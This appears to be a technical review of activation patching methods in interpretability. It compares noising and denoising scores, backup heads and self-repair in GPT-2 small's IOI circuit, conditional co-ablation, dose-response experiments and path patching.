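The approximation drops all terms of third order and above, so it is most reliable when the changes are small. The change from patching between sentences with entirely different names may not be small. The definition of INT as a combination of four runs applies to changes of any size.

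### Compiled models

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models built with Tracr, which compiles a short human-written program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The first version of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that INT is very small in these models and attributes this to their construction, which makes them piecewise affine, meaning that their computation consists of straight-line pieces joined together. If this is right, a patching method could score well on compiled models in either direction and still give conflicting results on a trained one, so benchmarks built from compiled models would be of little use for studying these conflicts.

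However, a function made of straight pieces has no curvature within a piece, so its INT is guaranteed to be 0 only if all four runs land on the same piece. Take $\max(0, A + B - 1)$, which a single neuron with a common activation function can compute. It is flat around the point where both inputs are 0, so the formula with second derivatives gives an INT of 0. But it is also an AND gate, with a value of 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its actual INT is 1. Whether all four runs land on the same piece depends on the program and the prompts, so a benchmark's authors would have to measure INT before assuming it is 0.

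### The no-interaction condition of 2020

Vig and colleagues had already met this question. They found that the total effect of changing the gender of a word was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them in such a non-linear model. For this to hold exactly, they needed an extra condition. In the letters used here, with the edited sentence as $x$, the condition is

$$Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$$

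The left side is the noising effect and the right side is the denoising effect. The no-interaction condition is therefore equivalent to INT being zero and the two directions agreeing.

Their evidence for it came mainly from patching attention weights, either in individual heads or in all heads at once. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changed "she" to "he". The effects were small. In GPT-2 small, the swap changed their measure of bias by about 25% on average. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that the decomposition worked because the prompts were so similar, which kept $\delta_M$ small. It refers to swapped professions, whereas the result for single heads came from swapped pronouns, but the argument applies equally well to both. If this is right, the 2020 result was correct for those prompts but gives no reason to assume that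 INT is small elsewhere.

In the same paper, by contrast, patching neurons together had a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. Vig and colleagues concluded that heads act largely independently, while neurons strengthen one another's effects.

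Some of the gap for neurons may come from the metric. Vig and colleagues measured bias as the probability of one word divided by the probability of another, and effects that add in the logits multiply in this ratio. If ten components each multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6 and the ten effects sum to 6. Together, however, they multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of about 109. This is also curvature, since $\Psi$ includes the metric. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several other metrics, so the ratio probably does not explain the whole gap.

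### How well the two rankings agree

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares how noising and denoising rank attention heads in GPT-2 small and two other small models. It measures their agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The correlation between the two directions' scores was nearly perfect, at 0.989, for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The two IOI correlations already mentioned, 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with unrelated names, are near the top and bottom of the range. Gender bias falls between them, at 0.826. The correlation was 0.517 for a "greater than" task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

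These results fit the prediction that noising and denoising give closer scores when the prompts are similar, but they don't rule out another explanation. The scores for swapped-name pairs may agree partly because each pair also occurs in reverse order, as the derivation in the previous section showed, and the same could be true of singular and plural pairs. Comparing the noising and denoising effects for each pair, rather than their averages, would separate the two explanations.

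Spearman correlation also gives every head equal weight. Most heads barely affect a given task, so small, meaningless differences among them can lower the correlation. A reader who cares about the highest-ranked heads needs their individual scores.

### Head by head in the IOI circuit

The revised preprint gives these scores for all 26 heads that Wang and colleagues reported. Each score is an average over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, in units of logit difference. The corrupted prompts use the same template with unrelated names. The ranks cover all 144 heads in the model, from most helpful to most harmful.

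| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Rank | Noising (NIE) | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 | −0.132 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 | −0.146 |
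| 9.7 | Backup | 0.154 | 9 | 0.336 | 11 | 0.181 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.126 | 11 | 0.052 | 29 | −0.074 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | −0.100 |
| 11.9 | Backup | 0.030 | 16 | 0.045 | 33 | 0.015 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.361 | 142 | −0.359 | 141 | 0.002 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 143 | −0.828 | 143 | 0.021 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |
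| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 7 | 0.960 | 4 | 0.706 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 8 | 0.991 | 3 | 0.794 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 10 | 0.505 | 6 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate token | −0.012 | 129 | 0.172 | 16 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | −0.142 | 139 | 0.181 | 14 | 0.322 |
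| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 5.9 | Induction | 0.006 | 32 | 0.380 | 9 | 0.374 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.001 | 52 | 0.443 | 8 | 0.442 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.001 | 59 | 0.106 | 22 | 0.106 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
| 2.2 | Previous token | −0.008 | 123 | 0.059 | 26 | 0.067 |

Noising and denoising rank the heads differently. Denoising puts the three name movers first. Noising puts an S-inhibition head and an induction head first, and the highest name mover comes tenth. Only four heads are in the top ten of both rankings: 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 and 10.0.

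Noising greatly understates the importance of the name movers. Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Restoring head 9.6 also raises the logit difference, but corrupting it slightly improves the model's answer, so it would look harmful on the noising score alone. This is probably because other heads do the same job when they have clean information, much like an OR gate. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0) rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

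The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads earlier in the chain all have denoising scores close to zero or slightly negative, although their noising scores reach 1.082. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* attributes the low denoising scores to the corrupted prompt, where detecting repeated names doesn't help because there are none.

The metric also helps explain the result. Restoring one of these heads gives the corrupted run a signal that a certain name is a repeat, and later heads may well turn their attention away from that name. But the metric compares "Mary" with "John", and neither name is in the corrupted prompt, so moving attention between the names that are there can hardly change it. A name mover's clean output already carries "Mary", so restoring it raises the "Mary" logit directly. S-inhibition heads also redirect attention, which is probably why their denoising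 scores are low too.

The two negative name movers come last in both directions because they lower the logit of the correct name. Their position is due more to ranking by signed score than to patching. If the heads were ranked by the absolute size of their scores, head 10.7 would be second by denoising and first by noising.

The top 26 heads ranked by noising include 19 of the 26 reported heads, and the top 26 ranked by denoising include 14. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the reported heads. The three they miss (10.7, 11.10 and 11.2) all have large negative scores. Noising's higher count is not strong evidence in its favour, because the reported heads were identified largely through noising experiments.

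The effects also vary widely across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the average effect, so a head's score on one pair may be several times the average or have the opposite sign. The scores also depend on the replacement activation. The first version of the preprint noised each head with its average activation over many corrupted prompts, which gave head 4.11 a noising score of 0.257. The revised version used the head's activation on the matching corrupted prompt, which gave a score of 0.451.

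### What the sign of INT shows

Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates to explain the difference between noising and denoising. The IOI scores broadly fit this explanation, with negative INT for the name movers and positive INT for the heads that supply them with information. But heads with the same sign can have different roles. Head 10.7 has a positive INT because it does less harm in a clean run than in a corrupted one, which is hard to describe as an AND gate. Backup head 9.7 also has a positive INT, unlike most backup heads. Wang and colleagues observed that it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, so it may be more like the S-inhibition heads.

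The first version of the preprint treated a negative INT as the mark of a backup mechanism, but the revised version is more cautious. Five of the eight backup heads have a negative INT, but the sign does not predict which of them respond when a researcher disables the name movers. Head 11.2 is the clearest counterexample. Its INT is 0.002, so noising and denoising give it practically the same score, yet it responds more than any other backup head to the loss of the three name movers. Corrupting it improves performance by 0.359 in a clean run but reduces performance by about 0.24 once the name movers are already corrupted.

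INT can be near zero even when a component depends strongly on others. It compares only two states of the bypass, entirely clean and entirely corrupted, so a head's dependencies on different parts of the bypass can cancel if they act in opposite directions.

### Whether denoising is the purer measure

The word "pure" suggests that denoising measures a component's own effect and that noising mixes in other effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* supports this by proving that PIE is a path-specific effect, meaning the effect that travels along chosen connections while the others are blocked. Here the chosen connections run through the component, and the bypass connections are blocked. According to this argument, noising can't be described this way because the bypass is active while the component changes.

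In this proof, though, "blocked" means held at the value from the corrupted prompt. The later layers still read that value, and it affects how they process the component's output. Holding the bypass at its clean value would isolate the same connections equally well, and the resulting effect would be NIE. The two scores measure the component against different backgrounds, and the algebra does not make the corrupted background more neutral than the clean one.

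As the previous section showed, when both prompts have a right answer, noising a pair is the same run as denoising the pair with its labels exchanged. Exchanging the labels therefore swaps PIE and NIE and reverses the sign of INT. A score that was "pure" now includes an interaction, although the model has computed the same activations. The distinction between PIE and NIE has a fixed meaning only if there is a reason to treat one prompt as the baseline.

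The IOI scores are the strongest evidence against preferring PIE. A researcher who ranked heads by denoising alone, to exclude the interaction, would discard almost the entire mechanism that detects the repeated name, because the importance of its heads comes almost entirely from interaction. The preprint acknowledges this and concludes that researchers should report INT instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems right, and the extra computation is modest. The two unpatched runs are needed anyway, so a noising sweep and a denoising sweep over the same pairs are enough to compute INT for every component.

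Software does not always make the difference clear. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them. It patches between a preferred and a rejected response, with noising as the default. It associates the two directions with different questions, necessity and sufficiency, but describes denoising as "the symmetric choice". The procedure is symmetric, since the two responses exchange places, but the scores may not be. Although the library computes the reward as a linear function of the model's final state, the layers between the patch and that state are still nonlinear.

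A researcher who patches in only one direction may not notice that the result is incomplete. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* makes this point about patching and weight edits in its idealised model, where redundancy looks like an overshooting recovery from one side and a dispensable component from the other. Head 9.9 looks nearly dispensable under noising, but its denoising score shows that it is not. Neither score shows which other heads compensate for its loss, because each patch leaves the whole bypass in a single state.

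## Backup components and self-repair

Name mover 9.9's noising score is only about a ninth of its denoising score, which suggests that something in the clean run makes up for most of its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. After an intervention on one component, later components change their output in a way that reduces the damage.

### How self-repair lowers a noising score

Suppose a researcher noises a name mover in the IOI task.

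1. The head no longer writes "Mary" into the residual stream.
2. Later layers read a stream that lacks this contribution but is otherwise clean.
3. A backup head in a later layer attends to "Mary" in the prompt and writes the name more strongly than before. A head that was lowering the logit of "Mary" may also lower it less.
4. The logit difference falls by the name mover's contribution minus whatever the later heads have added back.

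Heimersheim and Nanda note that the repair is usually partial, and cite a figure of 70% from the early study of self-repair that named the Hydra effect. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4 and the name mover contributes 2 of it directly. Noising removes the 2, and later heads add back 70% of it, or 1.4. The patched run has a logit difference of 4 − 2 + 1.4 = 3.4, so the noising effect is 0.6. Another head with an effect of 1 and no backup would rank higher, even though it contributes half as much.

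The effect of denoising the same head depends on what the later heads do in the corrupted run. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is 0 and restoring the name mover directly adds 2. The total can still differ from 2, depending on the later heads.

| Later heads in the corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not react to the restored name mover | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 |
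| Take away 1.4 when it is restored, just as they add 1.4 when it is lost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Self-repair therefore makes noising and denoising disagree only if the later heads react differently in a clean run than in a corrupted one.

The first assumption is plausible for IOI prompts corrupted with unrelated names. Backup name movers and negative name movers both act on names they attend to in the prompt, and "Mary" is not in the corrupted prompt, so they can do little in response when a patch puts "Mary" into the residual stream. If they do nothing, the noising and denoising scores of head 9.9 imply that later components compensate for 1 − 0.294/2.575, or 89%, of its contribution in the clean run.

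Noising ranks head 9.9 twelfth in this circuit and gives head 9.6 a negative score. Heimersheim and Nanda are therefore too optimistic for this circuit when they argue that a head usually remains detectable after self-repair because even 30% of a large effect is fairly large.

### How researchers found it

Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in 2022 when they disabled the three primary name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The model could still do the task. Heads that had contributed little now wrote the indirect object's name to the output, and the two negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer. Wang and colleagues called the backup heads the most surprising redundancy they found, and warned that such heads make complete mechanisms harder to find because ablation reveals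 a different structure from the one in the intact model.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when one whole layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B is ablated, another layer compensates. They also found that late MLP layers suppress the model's top prediction.

Some self-repair happens without backup components. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. When a name mover stops writing "Mary", head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, so its logit falls by less than the name mover's own contribution, even though no other head has replaced the name mover.

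Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, described two further mechanisms, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* summarises. One is a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons in late MLP layers, which counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated. The other is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. If ablating a head shrinks the stream from a length of 10 to 9, normalisation multiplies what remains by 10/9. Contributions that added up to a logit difference of 3 then add up to 3.33, although no remaining component has changed its output. Patching should cause less of this effect than setting an output to zero, because the replacement activation is usually similar in size to the original. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to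 have a single mechanism.

### Where the recovery comes from in GPT-2 small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how zeroing the outputs of the three name movers changes the direct contributions of all 144 heads. A direct contribution is what a head's output adds to the logit difference without passing through later layers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
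|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The other heads make up for about 90% of the lost contribution, compared with 70% in the worked example. The documented backup name movers supply slightly less than half of this recovery. The rest comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution changes from harmful to helpful. Gong and colleagues do not report these heads' contributions separately, but the group includes the two negative name movers, so reduced suppression probably accounts for part of the change.

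Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot react to the loss of a name mover, because they are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and the third name mover is in a later layer. Their outputs stay the same, so they can become more important only through later computation, such as rescaling by the final normalisation.

Because of this redundancy, removing these heads one at a time understates their combined effect. Removed individually, the eleven name movers and backups reduce the logit difference by amounts that add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduces it by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the combined effect is about equal to the sum of the individual effects. Even with all eleven name movers and backups removed, about half of the original logit difference remains.

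### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) is a method for finding backup components that the researcher doesn't already know. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, and CoAx tests which other components matter more once that set is removed.

Let $S$ be the primary set and $u$ a candidate head. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model, and $z_M$ the logits after removing a set of heads $M$. The effect of removing $u$, first with $S$ present and then with $S$ already removed, is

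$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

The score is the growth in the size of that effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how unevenly the removal shifts the logits across the vocabulary. It is the variance of the shifts, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A removal that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives $\mathcal{E} = 0$. The method needs no labels because $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't depend on the correct answer.

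A head's score is the effect of removing it after the primary set is gone, minus the effect of removing it from the intact model. This separates backups from heads that matter in both conditions. For example, a head with effects of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.08, while a head with an effect of 0.50 in both conditions scores 0.

#### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their example has a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$, both with an activation of 1. A variable $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. The logits are

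$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [q + (1 - q)\,a_b]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is the contribution that the behaviour needs. With $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to $a_b$ is also zero. The same is true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula. Any score based on each component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore rate the two equally. With $q = 0$, however, the bracket equals $a_b$, so removing $b$ now removes $w$, while removing $n$ still does nothing.

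The bracket is the OR gate from earlier in another form, since $q + (1 - q)a_b = q + a_b - q a_b$, so denoising could find this backup. If the corrupted prompt switches off both the primary path and $b$, restoring $b$ alone brings back $w$. The proof does not cover this case because it concerns only measurements on the intact model.

Denoising would miss a different kind of backup, one that outputs nothing until the primary path fails, because its saved clean activation would be empty and restoring it would have no effect. Head 10.6 falls between the two kinds. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution is 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed, so its clean activation carries only part of what the head can contribute.

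A second proof shows that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set, including those that involve several members at once. This quantity resembles INT, but CoAx changes only the chosen set rather than the whole bypass, so it can show which components a backup compensates for.

#### Results on the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads on 96 prompts. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

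| Ranking method | What it uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, a gradient-based estimate of ablation effects | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name movers | Model without name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both, by subtraction | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects in CoAx | Both, by division | 0.984 |

AtP* is the best of the intact-model attribution baselines. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to AtP*, its score rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

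The noising and denoising ranks in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* give an ROC-AUC of about 0.67 for noising and 0.86 for denoising when the three name movers are excluded. Those experiments used different prompts and signed scores, so the numbers are only roughly comparable with those in the table. They suggest that denoising finds many of the backups that noising misses, without needing a primary set.

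The ROC-AUC of 0.941 also makes the top of the CoAx ranking look more accurate than it is. Because only 8 of the 141 heads are documented backups, a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still rank many other heads near the top. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking include four of the documented backups, and the top twenty include six.

GPT-2's backup heads are hard to see in single-ablation scores, but the intact model also reveals more about them than the proof might suggest. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the indirect object gives 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93. Neither ranking requires an ablation, although both depend on knowing which heads are the name movers or what they do.

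#### Matched controls

A high score could mean that any sufficiently damaging ablation exposes the same late heads. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the logits, and depth in the model. On new prompts, ablating these sets recovered the backups with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Ablating the induction heads as the primary set gave 0.359 and ablating the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, although either ablation did over four times as much damage as removing the name movers.

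A single name mover was enough for a score of 0.94, so the primary set does not have to be complete. Adding heads from outside the circuit was more harmful, lowering the score to 0.92 with one head and to 0.74 with four.

All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method that simply favoured late heads would also score well. CoAx still scored 0.909 when the candidates came only from those layers. Normalisation does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their intact values, the backups kept about 81% of their growth, and the score rose to 0.983 because the other heads grew less. CoAx also scored well when they replaced outputs with average activations (0.974) or randomly sampled ones (0.961) instead of zeros.

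They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. With the name movers removed, they fixed the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which kept these heads from reacting to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But the top eight from AtP* contain none of the documented backups, and fixing those lowered the logit difference by 1.36. A large drop in this test therefore shows that the heads' reactions matter, but not that the heads are backup name movers.

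#### Other circuits and other models

Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker, because no other model has a documented list of backups. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed each of four kinds of primary head, then held other heads fixed one at a time and used the resulting loss as a measure of repair. The CoAx ranking correlated positively with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, so the score is a weak predictor of how much repair a particular head performs.

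They then tested eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on repeating a random sequence of tokens. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In all eight models, removing ten more heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random ones, by an average factor of 6.70. AtP* did slightly better on average, at 6.86, without using any data from the model after the induction heads were removed. Because the test measures total damage, heads that were important all along also score well. The results show that CoAx selects important heads in other models, but give little evidence that those heads are dormant backups.

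### Self-repair as a dose response

A backup component may switch on only when the name movers fail, or it may change gradually with the strength of their signal. Comparing a model with and without its name movers cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, tests them by varying the strength of the signal. It claims that apparent self-repair comes from a connection already active in the intact model.

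The method uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on one prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the other, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The experimenter sets the component to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

and calls $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value. At 0 it is halfway between the two prompts and does not favour either answer. At −1 it has the other prompt's value, which is ordinary noising if that prompt is the corrupted one.

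At each dose, the experimenter measures how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer. The paper reports that this contribution is close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$, which the paper calls a counterweight, contributes more as the earlier signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of −0.332 on true statements and a slope of −0.727, so its fitted contribution is −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 under a full swap. An experimenter who measured only the normal dose and the full swap might conclude that the swap had recruited the neuron as a backup, when its contribution had been rising steadily as the signal weakened.

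#### Experiments on four larger models

In the main experiments, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied how strongly they intervened on these neurons and measured 81 later components, mostly individual neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

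Of the 81, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Rescaling by normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

The straight line is an approximation. Adding a quadratic term cut the squared error on the held-out doses to about a sixth, though it barely changed the slopes. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted. The results are still evidence against a sudden switch within the tested range.

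The paper also suggests why earlier measurements of self-repair were so noisy. Ablation gives each prompt a different dose because the same replacement value lies at a different distance from each pair's midpoint. Replacing head 9.6 with its average activation gave a median dose close to 0, but 40% of prompt pairs received a dose outside the range −1 to 1.

#### The test on GPT-2 small

For the IOI task, the researchers varied heads 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. Ten of the heads they studied were in layers 10 and 11, so changes to 9.6 and 9.9 could affect them. Seven of the ten responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, and backup head 11.2 was next at −0.127. This supports copy suppression as a major cause of repair in this circuit. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved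 response, which became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

Gong and colleagues provide independent support for a gradual response. They reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25% and measured how much performance dropped, on average, when they removed a backup. The drop grew almost evenly, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. It was already above zero in the intact model, so the backups as a group were never fully dormant.

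The two papers are harder to reconcile on head 10.6. Its slope in the dose experiment is indistinguishable from zero, yet Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution triples when they set the name movers to zero. The dose experiment instead exchanged the names and measured the total effect. Either difference could matter, but neither paper tests which one does.

The word "counterweight" also implies more than the IOI result supports. A negative slope means that a head contributes more when the name movers' signal is weaker, not that it works against them in the intact model. Head 10.7 does work against them, but the eight documented backups together add 0.567 to the logit difference without any ablation. Name mover 10.0 also has a negative slope. "Backup" is still a reasonable description of heads that help in the intact model and help more when name movers are ablated, as long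 as it doesn't imply that they are inactive until then. The paper does not rule out components that become active only under ablation.

A gradual response also doesn't explain the difference between noising and denoising. If later heads respond linearly, with the same slope in clean and corrupted runs, they reduce both scores equally, as in the second row of the worked example's table. To produce the difference for head 9.9, their response must depend on the rest of the prompt, for example on whether it contains "Mary" for them to attend to.

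### Whether a dormant backup belongs to the circuit

One could object that a dormant backup is not part of the circuit. A circuit is supposed to explain how the model produces its answer, and on a normal prompt the model produces it without the backup. The backup matters only after a researcher has put the model into a state it would not normally enter. Including every component that could matter after some intervention might make the circuit very large. Heimersheim and Nanda say that backup behaviour does not fit well with their attempts to define a circuit.

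The objection is strongest for a completely dormant component, like the one in the proof. The documented backups in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant, since removing all eight from the intact model reduces performance by 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers does. A rule that excluded the backups because the model can do without them would also exclude the name movers.

Noising has the same difficulty. A researcher who includes a head in the circuit because corrupting it breaks the behaviour is already relying on how the model responds to the corruption, and the backup heads are part of that response. Head 9.9's low noising score would be misleading in an account that left them out.

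Whether to include backup components also depends on the circuit's purpose. Someone describing how information reaches the output on normal prompts can reasonably leave out a component that contributes nothing on those prompts, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour or predict the effect of an ablation needs to include the backups. Removing the name movers lowers GPT-2's logit difference on the task by only 11%, whereas someone relying on a circuit without backups would expect it to ruin performance. Gong and colleagues add components to a circuit relative to a stated failure, so a head can be a backup for the name movers only. When they tested how well the circuit reproduces the model's response to losing the name movers, adding the top eight CoAx heads cut the error from 0.47 to 0.24.

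## Which pathways a patch may affect

Backup heads can hide the loss of a name mover because, in ordinary activation patching, the patch can affect every later component. A researcher can instead send the patched value to only some of those components and hold the rest at their original values. This choice can change a component's score as much as the direction of patching does, or reverse the score's sign.

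### Total and direct effects

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains the choice of pathways with a diagram of three nodes. A feeds B and C, and C feeds B, so A reaches B directly and through C. Overwriting A and recomputing everything after it gives A's total effect on B. Overwriting only the value that A passes to B, while C still receives A's original value, gives the direct effect.

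With made-up numbers, let C = A and B = 5 + 2A − 3C, where A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising then gives these results:

| Which nodes receive the corrupted A | C | B | Noising effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | |
| B and C (total effect) | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| B only (direct effect) | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| C only (indirect effect) | 0 | 7 | −3 |

A's total effect is slightly harmful, but its direct effect is helpful. A directly raises B by 2, but it also activates C, which lowers B by 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the equations are linear. For the same reason, denoising would give the same three numbers.

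Here, a component's "direct effect" is the part of its effect that bypasses later components. In the discussion of mediation analysis, the term referred to the part of the prompt change's effect that bypassed the component.

Patching a single edge is easy in a transformer because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs. To corrupt only the edge from A to B, the researcher changes B's input, before normalisation, from $x_B$ to

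$$x_B - A(x) + A(x')$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one.

Lieberum and colleagues measured direct and total effects in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 80 layers of 64 heads, on multiple-choice questions. They found 45 heads and MLP layers that supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the logit of the right answer letter. These components' total effects only loosely matched their direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly because later heads used its output to determine which letter to copy. They suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, but they did not test this. They also mention that mixing activations from two prompts and fixing the normalisation scale in the direct-effect calculation may have introduced artefacts.

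### Path patching, run by run

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one component on chosen receivers. For example, testing whether S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the name movers through their queries takes four runs.

| Run | Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | What the model recomputes | What the researcher saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Nothing | Everything | The output of every head |
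| 2 | Corrupted | Nothing | Everything | The output of head 8.6 |
| 3 | Clean | Head 8.6, with its value from run 2, and every other head, with its value from run 1 | MLP layers and normalisation | The name movers' queries |
| 4 | Clean | The name movers' queries, with their values from run 3 | Everything else | The logits |

Run 3 gives the queries the name movers would have if head 8.6 changed and no other head changed in response. Run 4 restores head 8.6's clean output, so the head can affect the answer only through the altered queries. If the receiver is the logits, the experiment ends with run 3.

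*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the method as leaving the rest of the network untouched. This is true of the route from the sender to the receiver, but everything after the receiver still changes in response to the patch.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched each head's path to the logits and found the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference when corrupted, and the two negative name movers, which raised it. Patching paths to the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads. When they corrupted the paths from all four heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Patching paths to the S-inhibition heads' values identified duplicate token and induction heads, and patching paths to the induction heads' keys identified the previous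 token heads.

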